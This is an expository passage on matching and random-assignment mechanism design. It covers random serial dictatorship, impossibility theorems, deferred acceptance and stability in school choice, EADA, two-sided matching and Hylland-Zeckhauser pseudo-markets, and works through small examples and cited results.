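The last row of the table is also Nesterov's theorem, published in 2017. With three or more people, no mechanism is strategy-proof, ex post efficient and envy-free. The proof needs only two sets of rankings, which differ in one person's report.

Take Ana, Ben and Cleo without any priorities. Ana ranks South, North, East. Ben ranks North, South, East. Cleo ranks North, East, South. Suppose a mechanism is ex post efficient and envy-free. Its table of chances then follows step by step:

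1. Ana never gets North. If she did, Ben or Cleo would have South, and both of them prefer North, so they would swap with her.
2. Ben and Cleo both rank North first, so each gets it with probability 1/2. Otherwise the one with the smaller chance would envy the other if he or she cared about little except North.
3. Cleo never gets South. It is her last choice and Ana's first, so the two of them would swap. Cleo therefore gets East with probability 1/2.
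4. Ana and Ben share the other half of East. Both rank it last, so each gets it with probability 1/4. Otherwise the one with the larger chance would envy the other if he or she liked North and South almost equally.

Now Ana claims to rank North, South, East. All three put North first, so each gets it with probability 1/3. Cleo still never gets South, because Ana or Ben would then have East and, according to the reports, would swap with her. She gets East with probability 2/3, and Ana and Ben each get it with probability 1/6.

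| | South | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, truthful | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ana, misreporting | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ana cuts her chance of getting her worst school from 1/4 to 1/6 by swapping the top two schools in her ranking. A strategy-proof mechanism would leave that chance unchanged, so this mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

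We can extend the argument to larger markets by adding people who each have a different favourite object that nobody else wants as much. Ex post efficiency requires that they receive those objects for certain, so the original three people face the same problem.

PS produces these chances, as in the earlier three-person example, so every envy-free and ex post efficient mechanism shares its flaw. RSD avoids the flaw by allowing Ben to envy Ana. Ana's chance of getting East is 1/6 whichever ranking she submits, but Ben's is 1/3 when she is truthful.

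The other way out is to give up efficiency. An equal lottery over all objects is strategy-proof and envy-free, but it ignores people's preferences. Basteck and Ehlers (2023), in *Strategy-proof and envy-free random assignment*, prove that no strategy-proof and envy-free mechanism can guarantee everyone their favourite object whenever all the favourites are different. They also report that, with n people and n objects that everyone accepts, such a mechanism that also avoids leaving acceptable objects idle can't guarantee a Pareto-efficient assignment with probability above 2/n, or 2% for 100 people.

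### How much envy RSD allows

RSD is strategy-proof but not envy-free. Strategy-proofness ensures that Ben wouldn't gain by submitting Ana's ranking, but doing so wouldn't give him her chances, because he would then be competing with her for South. He would get South with probability 1/2, North with probability 1/6 and East with probability 1/3, so his chance of avoiding East would be no better than before. Ana has her chances because only she ranks South first. Wikipedia's article on the mechanism wrongly inferred envy-freeness from strategy-proofness as recently as 2023.

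Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, measure envy by dividing the value a person puts on someone else's lottery by the value they put on their own. If Ben values North at 1, South at just under 1 and East at 0, his own lottery is worth about 2/3 to him and Ana's is worth about 5/6, so the ratio is about 5/4.

The ratio can't exceed 2. Each order in which Ben chooses before Ana has a counterpart in which the two trade places. In the first order, Ben chooses earlier, so he likes his school at least as much as hers. In the second, Ana chooses from the same seats Ben could choose from in the first, so he likes his school from the first order at least as much as hers from the second. Over the two orders, her schools are therefore worth at most twice as much to him as his own.

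The true maximum is √2, or about 1.41. Earlier work found a sequence of markets in which the ratio approaches this number, and Connor and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds it. The bound assumes that no object has a negative value. The ratio also depends on where a person's scale starts, because adding the same amount to all of Ben's values would bring it closer to 1.

### Seats that stay empty

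So far, everyone has been willing to take any object. In practice, a family may prefer a private school to some of the public ones, so a seat can stay empty. RSD never leaves a seat empty while someone prefers it to the place they got. But a seat may be empty in one draw while, in another, someone who would have taken it gets no seat.

Martini proved in 2016 that when people can reject objects, every strategy-proof mechanism that treats equals equally is wasteful for some rankings. An object has a positive chance of staying empty while someone who wants it has a positive chance of getting something worse. An ordinally efficient mechanism never does this, because moving the unused probability to that person would help them and harm no one. Martini's theorem thus uses a weaker efficiency condition than Bogomolnaia and Moulin's, but it holds only where people can opt out. It also needs equal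 treatment, because a fixed serial dictatorship is strategy-proof and wastes nothing.

Basteck and Ehlers asked in 2026 how large the waste has to be. Here is one of their examples, with names added. Each person would rather have nothing than an object that isn't on their list.

| Person | Acceptable objects, best first |
|---|---|
| Rosa | a, c |
| Sam | b, c |
| Tess | b, a |
| Uma | b, a |

Under RSD, object c goes unassigned when Rosa and Sam are the first two to choose, since they take a and b. That happens in 4 of the 24 orders. Rosa gets nothing when she is last and Sam isn't first, because Tess, Uma and Sam have then taken all three objects. That also happens in 4 of the 24 orders. The organiser could add 1/6 to Rosa's chance of getting c without taking anything from anyone else, but RSD doesn't.

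With at least four people and three objects, any mechanism that is strategy-proof, ex post efficient and treats equals equally wastes at least 1/6 in this sense for some rankings. RSD never wastes more than 1/6 when there are exactly four people or exactly three objects, so no mechanism with these properties can improve on its worst case there. Some others waste as much as 5/24.

An empty object might also be useful to several people at once. Suppose Rosa accepts a and then b, Sam accepts c and then b, Tess accepts only a, and Uma accepts only c. Object b stays empty if Rosa chooses before Tess and Sam chooses before Uma, which happens with probability 1/4. Rosa and Sam each get nothing with probability 1/8, so together they could use the full 1/4 probability that b is empty. On this measure, the smallest possible worst case for mechanisms with the same three properties is 1/4, and RSD achieves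 it when there are three objects.

These bounds apply to a single object. If a city contained many separate copies of the four-person market, the expected number of wasted seats would grow with the number of copies.

Using DA with a separate lottery for each school lowers the waste of c in the first example from 1/6 to 1/9. With four people and three objects, this mechanism's waste is always below 1/6 on the first measure but can reach 1/4 on the second. The mechanism is also not ex post efficient. It is still unknown whether a mechanism that drops ex post efficiency but keeps strategy-proofness and equal treatment could entirely avoid the first kind of waste.

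### When RSD is the only mechanism left

An organiser who gives up ordinal efficiency and envy-freeness can still have strategy-proofness, ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with three people and three objects, RSD is the only mechanism with all three properties, if mechanisms that always give everyone the same chances of getting each object count as the same. Whether RSD is the only one for every market size remained open for more than twenty years.

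Brandt and colleagues worked on a stronger conjecture that would have settled the question, and reduced it to whether a certain matrix has full rank. The matrix has about 5 million columns for four people and 622 billion for five. In early versions of their paper, they reported that a computer had confirmed RSD's uniqueness for up to five people, but they later doubted the program and withdrew the claim.

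They were right to do so, because the claim is false for five people. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, constructed other mechanisms with all three properties, and their construction covers every market with at least five people and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman then classified the remaining sizes:

| People | Numbers of objects for which RSD is the only mechanism |
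|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Any number (2 or more) |
| 4 | 4 only |
| 5 or more | None |

Earlier researchers had settled the case of four people and four objects by computer, and Ben Zaquen and Holzman proved it by hand through a long case analysis.

That case also gives a quick proof of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility theorem. Ordinal efficiency implies ex post efficiency, so with four people and four objects, any mechanism satisfying their conditions would have to be RSD. But RSD isn't ordinally efficient, as we saw in the example of Gil, Hana, Ivo and Jana's rooms. Adding people with separate favourites extends the argument to larger markets.

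The smallest market where another mechanism rivals RSD has four people competing for two seats, a and b. Suppose Rosa and Sam prefer a, and Tess and Uma prefer b. Under RSD, each gets their preferred seat with probability 5/12 and the other with probability 1/12. The organiser could instead draw one winner from each pair, so that everyone gets their preferred seat with probability 1/2, and run RSD for any other split of preferences.

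This rule is still strategy-proof. Everyone always gets a seat with probability 1/2, so lying helps only if it raises the chance of getting the preferred seat. If Rosa pretends to prefer seat b, three people appear to want it, and her chance of getting seat a falls to 1/6. If three people want the same seat, each gets it with probability 1/3, and any of them who pretends to prefer the other seat loses that chance.

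So RSD isn't always the best mechanism with these properties. In this market the alternative gives everyone better chances when preferences split evenly and the same chances otherwise. Ben Zaquen and Holzman sketch an extension to any market with at least two more people than objects.

Basteck and Ehlers show that when everyone receives an object, no other strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies bounded invariance dominates RSD. Bounded invariance means that when an agent reorders the objects ranked below x, no one's chance of receiving x changes. The theorem doesn't rule out a dominating mechanism that lacks bounded invariance.

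### Groups that misreport together

RSD's uniqueness in small markets also helps explain Sophie Bade's 2016 theorem that ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals rule out group strategy-proofness. For three people and three objects, it is enough to show that a group can gain by misreporting under RSD, because no other strategy-proof mechanism meets both conditions.

In the earlier example, three students all rank the schools a, b, c. Students 1 and 2 have utilities (4, 1, 0), and student 3 has (3, 2, 0). Suppose students 1 and 2 both submit a, c, b, and student 3 submits b, a, c. RSD then always gives b to student 3, which is the better allocation from that example. Each student's expected utility is 2, compared with 5/3 if all three report truthfully, so they all gain by lying together.

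The agreement would be hard to keep. If the others stick to it, student 1 can raise her expected utility to about 2.17 by submitting her true ranking, and student 3 can raise hers to about 2.33 in the same way. The mechanism is strategy-proof for individuals, so honesty is still each student's best reply to the others' lies. Bade's theorem is therefore a greater worry for organisers when group members can check each other's forms or punish someone who breaks a promise.

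### Conditions that single out RSD

*An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) shows that, at every market size, RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies ex post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and probabilistic monotonicity, a stronger condition than strategy-proofness. Probabilistic monotonicity requires that the probability of a complete assignment not fall when people change their rankings, as long as nobody moves a new object above the one that assignment gives them. The result holds whether or not people can reject objects.

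The mechanism that draws one winner from each pair violates it. In one possible assignment, Rosa gets a, Uma gets b, and Sam and Tess get nothing. If Tess changes her preferred seat from b to a, this assignment is no better or worse for her because she still gets nothing, so its probability should stay the same. The probability stays at 1/6 under RSD but falls from 1/4 to 1/6 under the pair mechanism.

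The organiser can keep strategy-proofness by adding Basteck's weak condition against bossiness. Suppose someone swaps two neighbouring objects on her list and her chance of getting an object z doesn't change. The condition requires that the probability of each complete assignment in which she gets z doesn't change either.

Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, instead strengthen strategy-proofness to obvious strategy-proofness. They prove that RSD is the only mechanism that meets this condition and is also Pareto efficient and symmetric. RSD is obviously strategy-proof when people choose in turn, but not when they submit lists beforehand.

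Adding more conditions doesn't always rule out every alternative. Basteck and Ehlers' alternatives already treat all people alike and all objects alike. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that some alternatives satisfy bounded invariance, and in large enough markets some even satisfy a ban on bossiness that applies only to individual chances.

Suppose the organiser takes any rule without lotteries that is strategy-proof, efficient and non-bossy, and assigns people to its roles at random. Basteck cites Bade's 2020 proof that this always gives everyone the same chances as RSD. For example, if the organiser handed out the objects at random and let people trade through TTC, everyone would have the same chances as if people had chosen in a random order.

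An organiser who insists on ordinal efficiency has to restrict how she shuffles the choosing order, for instance by shuffling only three neighbouring people, and so give up equal treatment. *Efficient mixtures of priority rules for assigning objects* (Harless and Phan, 2022) identifies the largest sets of choosing orders she can mix without losing efficiency.

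## Priorities, stability and the efficiency lost to truthful reporting

The theorems about random serial dictatorship (RSD) treat schools as objects without priorities. When a district gives some students priority at some schools, requiring a stable assignment can leave students with worse places than necessary, even if there is no lottery and everyone ranks truthfully. In school choice, an assignment is stable if no student gets a school she would refuse, and no student would rather attend a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than hers.

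### A swap that stability forbids

In the market of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana ranks South, North, East, and the other two rank North, South, East. The priority order is Ana, Cleo, Ben at North, and Ben, Ana, Cleo at South and East. Deferred acceptance (DA) gives Ana North, Ben South and Cleo East, although Ana and Ben would both gain by swapping.

Cleo's application to North causes the loss because it sets off the rejections that lead to North rejecting her. She ends up at East, where she would have been if she had never applied to North.

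No other stable assignment avoids the loss. Gale and Shapley proved that when priorities have no ties, DA gives every student a school she likes at least as much as her school in any other stable assignment. The swap dominates DA's result, so it also dominates every other stable assignment in this market. Since no assignment here is both stable and efficient, no mechanism can always produce one that is both.

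Top trading cycles (TTC) makes the swap, but Cleo can then complain that Ben got into North with a lower priority than hers. Che and colleagues prove that when each school has one seat, no other efficient and strategy-proof mechanism can avoid some of TTC's priority violations without creating new ones. The proof doesn't extend to schools with several seats. Districts have nearly always chosen DA instead, and Che and colleagues suggest this is because TTC is hard to explain to parents, who also may not tolerate violations of their priorities.

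### Why no strategy-proof mechanism improves on deferred acceptance

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, proved that a mechanism cannot be strategy-proof if it always gives students at least their DA school and sometimes a better one. Onur Kesten had already proved this for mechanisms that are also Pareto efficient.

Suppose a mechanism never leaves anyone worse off than DA does, and that it makes the swap in the three-student market, so Ana gets South. Then suppose Ana lists only South. Under DA, Cleo keeps North, Ben takes South from Ana, and Ana gets nothing. The improved mechanism must also leave Cleo at North, because that is her favourite. Ben must then get South, because he can't do worse than under DA and North is full. So Ana gets nothing under the improved mechanism. If South really were the only school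 she would accept, she could get it by adding North to her list, so the mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

The general proof has the same two steps:

1. An improvement on DA never places a student whom DA leaves without a place. Everyone with a place keeps one, so placing an extra student would mean that some school takes more students than it did under DA. That school had an empty seat under DA, and a student who now gets in prefers it to what she had. DA would have given her that seat when she applied.
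2. Take a student to whom the improved mechanism gives a better school than DA does, and suppose she lists only that school. DA can't give it to her, or she could have manipulated DA. So DA leaves her without a place, and by the first step the improved mechanism does too. Her longer list would get her the school, so she has a reason to misreport if it is the only one she wants.

TTC is strategy-proof, so for some rankings it must make someone worse off than DA does. If Ana lists only South, TTC still lets her get South by trading Ben her priority at North. Cleo then gets East, whereas DA would have given her North.

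### Lotteries that act as priorities

Most districts' priorities leave many students tied. The organiser breaks the ties by lottery, and DA then treats a better lottery number as if it were a real priority. This can block swaps that no policy forbids.

With a single lottery, each student has one number that counts at every school, while with multiple lotteries, each student draws a new number at each school. If the three schools had no priorities, a single lottery would turn DA into a serial dictatorship, which is always efficient. Multiple lotteries would produce the bad outcome for Ana and Ben, or the same outcome with Cleo in Ben's role, in one draw out of six. This happens when Ana comes first at North and the student who comes last there beats her at South.

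Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth helped New York City redesign its high school admissions in 2003–04, when more than 90,000 students entered each year. Stability mattered because some schools ranked applicants themselves. Under the old system, according to a city official, a school with 100 places might declare only 40 and fill the rest outside the process. Officials at first wanted a separate lottery at each programme because they were concerned about fairness. Simulations with the students' actual lists persuaded them to use a single lottery.

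Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues later ran 250 lotteries of each kind on the lists that eighth graders submitted in 2006–07. They then improved the single-lottery results in two stages, first keeping them stable and then ignoring stability:

| Assignment | Students with first choice | Students without a place |
|---|---|---|
| DA, separate lotteries | 29,850 | 5,427 |
| DA, single lottery | 32,105 | 5,613 |
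| Improved, still stable | 32,702 | 5,613 |
| Improved further, efficient | 34,708 | 5,613 |

The single lottery gave about 2,250 more students their first choice, but separate lotteries gave more students one of their top eight choices and left fewer without a place. The number without a place didn't change when the researchers improved on the DA assignment, as the proof above implies.

The first stage moved about 1,500 students, or 1.9% of the total, to a school they preferred, without harming anyone or violating any real priority. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues treat this gain as the efficiency lost to strategy-proofness. The second stage moved about 4,300 students, or 5.5%, to a school they preferred, and the researchers treat this gain as the efficiency lost to stability. But the second stage also gave about 34,900 students a legitimate complaint, because a school they preferred had taken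 someone with a lower priority or ranking. More than 90% of these complaints involved programmes that ranked applicants themselves and might have tried to get round the result. The same exercise in Boston found negligible losses of both kinds.

These figures treat the submitted lists as true rankings and assume that students would submit the same lists even under a mechanism that rewards misreporting. If students misreported, the gains could be smaller.

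The organiser can also look for improvements before the draw. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) proposes choosing a lottery over stable assignments that gives students better chances than DA with an ordinary lottery.

### Two ways to recover the loss

Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin devised the method that produced the first stage of improvement in New York, called stable improvement cycles, in 2008. It has four steps:

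1. Run DA with ties broken by lottery.
2. For each school, find the students who prefer it to their current place. Shortlist those with the highest priority, ignoring the lottery.
3. Look for a loop of students in which each is on the shortlist for the school that the next one holds. Give each student in the loop the next one's seat.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no loops.

Suppose North's policy puts Ana first but ties Ben and Cleo, and the lottery favours Cleo. DA then gives the same result as before. Ben and Cleo both want North, and both are on its shortlist. Ana and Cleo want South, but only Ana is on its shortlist because her priority is higher. Ana and Ben therefore form a loop and trade places. The result is still stable because everyone who moves has at least as high a priority as anyone else who wanted the seat. Erdil and Ergin proved that a stable assignment always has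 such a loop if another stable assignment dominates it, so the procedure stops only when no other stable assignment dominates the current one.

If North's policy really does put Cleo above Ben, he isn't on the shortlist and no loop exists. Kesten (2010), in *School Choice with Consent*, proposed asking students like Cleo to waive priorities that don't affect their own places. Tang and Yu (2014), in *A new perspective on Kesten's school choice with consent idea*, found a simpler way to run this mechanism, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA):

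1. Run DA.
2. Find the schools that never rejected anyone. Fix the places of their students, and remove those students and schools. Also remove any students without a place.
3. If a removed student did not consent, bar students with lower priority from every school she would have preferred to her own result.
4. Run DA again with everyone who is left, and repeat until nobody is.

In the example, only East rejects nobody, so Cleo leaves with her seat there. If she has consented, Ana and Ben apply to their favourites in the next run and both get in. If she hasn't, Ben isn't allowed to apply to North, and the second run gives the same result as the first. Consent doesn't affect Cleo's own place, because the organiser fixes it before using her consent. She also has nothing to trade, because East rejected nobody and so no other student prefers it to the school they have.

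In *Stable Improvement Cycle Mechanism Versus Efficiency-adjusted Deferred Acceptance Mechanism*, Kitahara and Okumura (2026) treat consent as a gap in the priority order. They show that, across all ways of breaking ties, the two methods produce the same set of assignments, namely the stable ones that no other stable assignment dominates. The result requires priorities to be transitive, meaning that if one student has priority over a second, and the second over a third, the first has priority over the third.

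Selective consent can break this condition. Suppose a student agrees to give way to the third student in the order but not to the second, and the second gives way to nobody. EADA can then violate a priority that nobody has waived. Stable improvement cycles always produce a stable assignment, but another stable assignment may dominate it. Kitahara and Okumura leave open how to find a best stable assignment in every such case.

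### Listing a school in order to trade it

Both methods improve on DA, so neither can be strategy-proof. Suppose Ana's true ranking is South, East, North, and the organiser uses either method, with North's tie broken in Cleo's favour or with Cleo's consent. If Ana ranks truthfully, she loses South to Ben and goes to East, and there is nothing to trade. If she claims to rank North second, DA sends her to North, which she then trades to Ben for South.

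The lie is risky unless Ana knows that Ben wants North. If his favourite is South, he won't trade, and she is stuck at North when she could have had East. Che and colleagues report a similar argument by Erdil and Ergin that, whatever school a student might gain by misreporting, she has some chance of getting an even better one by reporting truthfully.

Students who don't want to misreport also face a problem. Ana got nothing under the improved mechanism when she listed only South, but she got South when she listed North below it. Pápai (2026) shows in *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* that this can happen under every mechanism that Pareto-improves on DA. Under DA, TTC and immediate acceptance, a student who can get a school with some list can also get it by listing that school alone. Every strategy-proof mechanism has this property, so Pápai's theorem implies the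 2009 result.

Under EADA, the number of extra schools a student may have to list has no upper limit as the market grows, because each one can set off another chain of rejections that she needs. A cap on list length therefore does more harm than under DA, where a student can still get any school on her menu by listing it. Under EADA, she might list a school and miss it because the cap left no room for the other schools she needed to list.

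Pápai found only one such mechanism in use. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, assigns secondary school places by DA and has recently introduced a restricted form of EADA as an option. This form protects the priorities set by law, so students can waive only other advantages, such as those from a lottery. The Flemish design studies had noted that a school lower on a student's list could act as a "springboard" to a higher one, and described the procedure as technically complicated and harder to explain.

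### When both sides have preferences

The earlier example of two doctors and two hospitals is enough to prove Roth's 1982 theorem that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides. Dev prefers City and Eva prefers Valley, while City prefers Eva and Valley prefers Dev. Exactly two assignments are stable. One gives both doctors their favourite hospital, and the other gives both hospitals their favourite doctor.

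A stable mechanism has to choose one of them, and either choice gives somebody a reason to misreport. If it favours the doctors, City gains by declaring Dev unacceptable, as it did under DA, because the only stable assignment is then the one that favours the hospitals. If it favours the hospitals, Dev gains by declaring Valley unacceptable, because the only stable assignment is then the one that favours the doctors.

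José Alcalde and Salvador Barberà showed in 1994 that no mechanism is strategy-proof for everyone, even when stability is weakened. They required only that the matching be Pareto efficient for the two sides together and that nobody get a partner they find unacceptable.

Takagi and Serizawa (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Matching Problems*, weakened stability in another way. They required only that two participants who rank each other first be matched, and that anyone who most wants to stay unmatched do so. The same four participants show that this is still too much:

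1. If the mechanism leaves anyone unmatched, that person can claim to like best whoever ranks him or her first, and the two must be matched. So everyone gets a partner, and either the doctors or the hospitals get their favourites.
2. Suppose the doctors do. City can declare Dev unacceptable, and it gains if it then gets Eva.
3. If City gets Dev anyway, it could do better by claiming that it wants nobody.
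4. If City gets nobody, Valley can take only one doctor, so the other has no post. If that is Dev, he can claim to like Valley best, and if it is Eva, she can claim to like City best. Both would then get a post.
5. If the hospitals get their favourites instead, the same argument works with the two sides reversed.

Takagi and Serizawa found a strategy-proof rule that meets a much weaker requirement, which is that everyone gets their favourite when all the favourites are mutual. But for most rankings the rule leaves everyone unmatched.

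City and Dev could gain by misreporting in Roth's example only because they could refuse a partner. *Minimizing Instability in Two-Sided Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanisms via Linear Programming* (Sugano, 2025) shows that if everyone must accept any partner, DA is strategy-proof for both sides when each side has two participants, so stability and strategy-proofness no longer conflict. With three on each side the conflict returns, and any mechanism without lotteries that is strategy-proof for both sides sometimes produces at least two blocking pairs, meaning pairs who prefer each other to their partners.

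A simple rule achieves this minimum. The first student takes her favourite school, and the stable rule for two then matches the other two students to the remaining two schools. This gives an average of 0.42 blocking pairs over all possible rankings, compared with 0.67 when the students choose in a fixed order.

Lotteries can do better. Sugano treats each pair's chance of being matched under every possible set of rankings as an unknown, and uses a computer to minimise total instability while keeping the mechanism strategy-proof for everyone. Without a lottery, this measure of instability equals the number of blocking pairs. Among mechanisms that leave nobody unmatched, the best has an average instability of 0.23, against 0.62 to 0.65 for versions of RSD. With three on each side, the problem has about 420,000 unknowns before Sugano uses symmetry to shrink it. For larger markets, Sugano extends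 the simple rule instead, and in simulations the extended rule removes only about 0.25 blocking pairs on average.

An organiser who can enforce the result may not need stability at all. Bade and Root (2023), in *Royal Processions*, identify the mechanisms that are efficient, treat the two sides alike, and prevent any group from gaining by misreporting together. In each round, the organiser picks one participant from each side, and both get their favourite among those who remain, unless one of the two wants the other but not the reverse. The mechanisms differ only in that case, where the rule for the round either lets the one who wants the match insist on it or requires both to agree. When only two participants are left on each side, many other rules also work.

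Alcalde and Barberà's theorem does not rule out these mechanisms because nobody can choose to stay unmatched. Bade and Root suggest using them for schemes such as the British one that matched Ukrainian refugees with host families, where the government could make residence permits depend on the match.

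## What happens when participants report utilities

The impossibility theorems for random assignment apply to mechanisms that use only rankings, so an organiser might hope to avoid them by asking for utilities. In the example with three students who all rank the schools a, b, c, an organiser who knew that students 1 and 2 have utilities (4, 1, 0) and student 3 has (3, 2, 0) could choose the allocation that all three prefer to equal chances.

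Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market produces allocations like this one. Its allocations are always ex ante efficient and envy-free, but participants can sometimes gain by misreporting their utilities. A 1990 theorem shows that no mechanism can remove this incentive without giving up efficiency or fairness.

### A market in probability shares

Each participant reports a utility for every object and receives a budget of 1 in artificial money, which is worthless anywhere else. Each object has a price for getting it with certainty, and a 40% chance of getting it costs 40% of that price. A computer then buys each participant the best lottery her budget allows, with chances that add up to 1. If two lotteries are equally good for her, the computer buys the cheaper one. This doesn't make her worse off, and it leaves more of the sought-after shares for people who want them more.

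The prices clear the market if, for each object, the chances people buy add up to its capacity. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist and can be chosen so that at least one object is free. Anyone who runs out of money can fill the rest of her lottery with a free object.

For the three students, prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c clear the market:

| Lottery | Cost | Worth to students 1 and 2 | Worth to student 3 |
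|---|---|---|---|
| a or c, with equal chances | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| b for certain | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal chances of a, b and c | 1 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

Every other lottery a student can afford is a mixture of the first two lotteries and c for certain, so none is better than the best of these three. Students 1 and 2 each buy a half chance of a and a half chance of c, and student 3 buys b. This fills each school exactly and gives every student an expected utility of 2.

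Other prices can also clear the same market. If a costs 2.4 and b costs 0.6, student 3 buys a with probability 2/9 and b with probability 7/9, which is worth 20/9 to her, or about 2.22. At these prices students 1 and 2 find a and b equally good value. Each gets a with probability 7/18, b with probability 1/9 and c with probability 1/2, which is worth 5/3, no more than equal chances of all three would be. Student 3 would prefer these prices and the others would prefer the first ones. Hylland and Zeckhauser noted that someone might misreport to steer the computer towards the prices she prefers, and suggested making its choice partly random.

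The result is ex ante efficient whichever clearing prices the computer finds. Suppose another table made someone better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must have a lottery that costs more than her budget, or the computer would have bought it for her. Everyone else's new lottery must cost at least as much as the old one, because the computer had already bought each of them the cheapest lottery at least that good. The new table would therefore cost more in total at the same prices, which is impossible because both tables give out the same seats.

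The result is also envy-free, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought anyone else's lottery. Nobody does worse than with equal chances, because everyone can afford them. Each person spends at most 1, so the average lottery, which gives equal chances, costs at most 1. The efficiency argument doesn't need equal budgets, so an organiser can favour older students, for example, by giving them larger budgets.

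If everyone instead starts with an equal share of every object and trades, clearing prices may not exist. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, two people prefer A, which has one place, and a third prefers B, which has two. Each starts with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. The third person sells her share of A but has nothing to spend the money on. If A costs more than B, the other two can each afford only the 1/3 chance of A they started with, so part of A goes unsold. If it doesn't, both want A for certain, but it has only one place. If each person has a budget of 1 instead, prices of 2 for A and 0 for B clear the market.

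### Finding the prices

Raising the price of any object that too many people want and lowering the price of any that too few want is an obvious method, but it can fail because a higher price sometimes increases demand. Suppose a student has utilities (10, 8, 0) and a costs 2. If b costs 0.5, her best lottery is a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3. If the price of b rises to 0.8, she can no longer afford as much of a, and her best lottery is a with probability 1/6 and b with probability 5/6.

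Hylland and Zeckhauser always found prices by trial and error in the examples they tried. They also adapted an algorithm by Herbert Scarf that gets as close to an optimal result as the organiser likes. But Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, proved that finding an exact solution is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Even approximate solutions are hard to find if the error must be small enough.

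Liu and colleagues' algorithm is fast but allows a larger error. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, it clears the market exactly, lets nobody overspend by more than about 0.076, and leaves nobody more than about 0.076 short of the best lottery that a budget of 1 could buy. A student might get a utility of 0.52 instead of 0.60, so the guarantee is fairly loose. It applies to the worst case, and ordinary markets may be much easier.

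Tröbst and Vazirani (2024) proved in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* that it is hard to find any table that is both ex ante efficient and envy-free, whether or not the organiser uses prices. They recommend a mechanism based on Nash bargaining, which picks the table that maximises the product of participants' utility gains. A computer can do this quickly even for thousands of people. The mechanism is ex ante efficient, but only approximately envy-free and strategy-proof. Nobody values another person's lottery at more than about twice her own, and lying can't much more than double anyone's expected utility.

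### When people don't maximise expected utility

The pseudo-market result relies on the assumption that people judge lotteries by expected utility. Becker and colleagues study how much of the result still holds without it. They require only that preferences be continuous, so that tiny changes in two lotteries never overturn a clear preference between them, and convex, so that mixing two lotteries that are each at least as good as a third never produces a lottery worse than the third.

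Clearing prices still exist, and the result is envy-free if budgets are equal. But the efficiency guarantee is weaker. No other table can make everyone strictly better off, though one may help some people without harming anyone.

In the counterexample, two people rank the objects a, b, c in that order. Given two lotteries, they prefer the one more likely to give the better object when one object is drawn from each. A third person prefers b to a and a to c, and is indifferent between b and c. At one set of clearing prices, each of the first two gets a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each, while the third gets b or c with probability 1/2 each.

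The third person finds this lottery exactly as good as any other. The organiser could therefore give her c for certain and let the other two toss a coin for a and b, which they would both prefer. But she would then envy them, because she prefers an even chance of a or b to c. In this market, no table is both efficient and envy-free.

The third person's inconsistent ranking causes the problem. Becker and colleagues prove that full efficiency returns for a broad class of preferences if everyone ranks the objects consistently and the computer always buys the cheapest of the best lotteries. In this class, a number for each pair of objects measures how strongly a person prefers one to the other, and she compares two lotteries by the average of these numbers when one object is drawn independently from each. If rankings may be inconsistent, the organiser can still achieve full efficiency by accepting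 an arbitrarily small amount of envy.

In one member of this class, every number is 1, 0 or −1. A person then prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better object, so the computer can run the market on rankings alone, without information about intensity. By that standard, the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) fails more often as markets grow. In simulations that Becker and colleagues cite, another table of probabilities gave everyone a lottery they preferred to their PS lottery for more than a quarter of preference profiles with four people and over 90% with seven.

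### How a lie can move the prices

The computer buys each participant the best lottery for the utilities they report, so nobody gains by lying if prices are fixed. But in a small market, one participant's report can change the prices, so a participant may gain by lying.

In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, with names added, three people compete for three single objects. Lena has utilities (100, 90, 0) for a, b and c, Max has (100, 60, 0), and Nora has (100, 10, 0). If all three report honestly, a costs 15/8, b costs 9/8 and c is free. Lena spends her whole budget on b and Nora spends hers on a. Max would get an expected utility of 53.3 from spending his whole budget on either a or b, so he is indifferent between them and gets what the others leave.

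The market clears only if Max is willing to buy both, so the price of b must be the same fraction of the price of a as his reported value for b is of his value for a. All three people spend their whole budgets, so the two prices also have to add up to 3. Max's report therefore determines both prices:

| Max's reported value for b | Price of a | Price of b | Max's chances of a, b, c | His true expected utility |
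|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | 15/8 | 9/8 | 7/15, 1/9, 19/45 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 12/7 | 9/7 | 5/12, 2/9, 13/36 | 55.0 |

When Max overstates how much he likes b, its price rises and Lena can afford only a 7/9 chance of it instead of 8/9. Max gets the 1/9 chance she gives up, which is worth 6.7 to him. The price of a falls, so Nora can afford more of it, and Max loses a 1/20 chance of a, worth 5. His best lie is to report 77.46, but it gains him hardly anything more than this one.

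Max needs to know a good deal about the others to lie profitably, and few people can move prices by slightly changing their reports. According to Hylland and Zeckhauser, the number who can is at most the number of objects minus two, ignoring coincidences such as two people with identical utilities. In a version of the example with 81 people and 27 places for each object, any lie would make the person with Max's utilities worse off.

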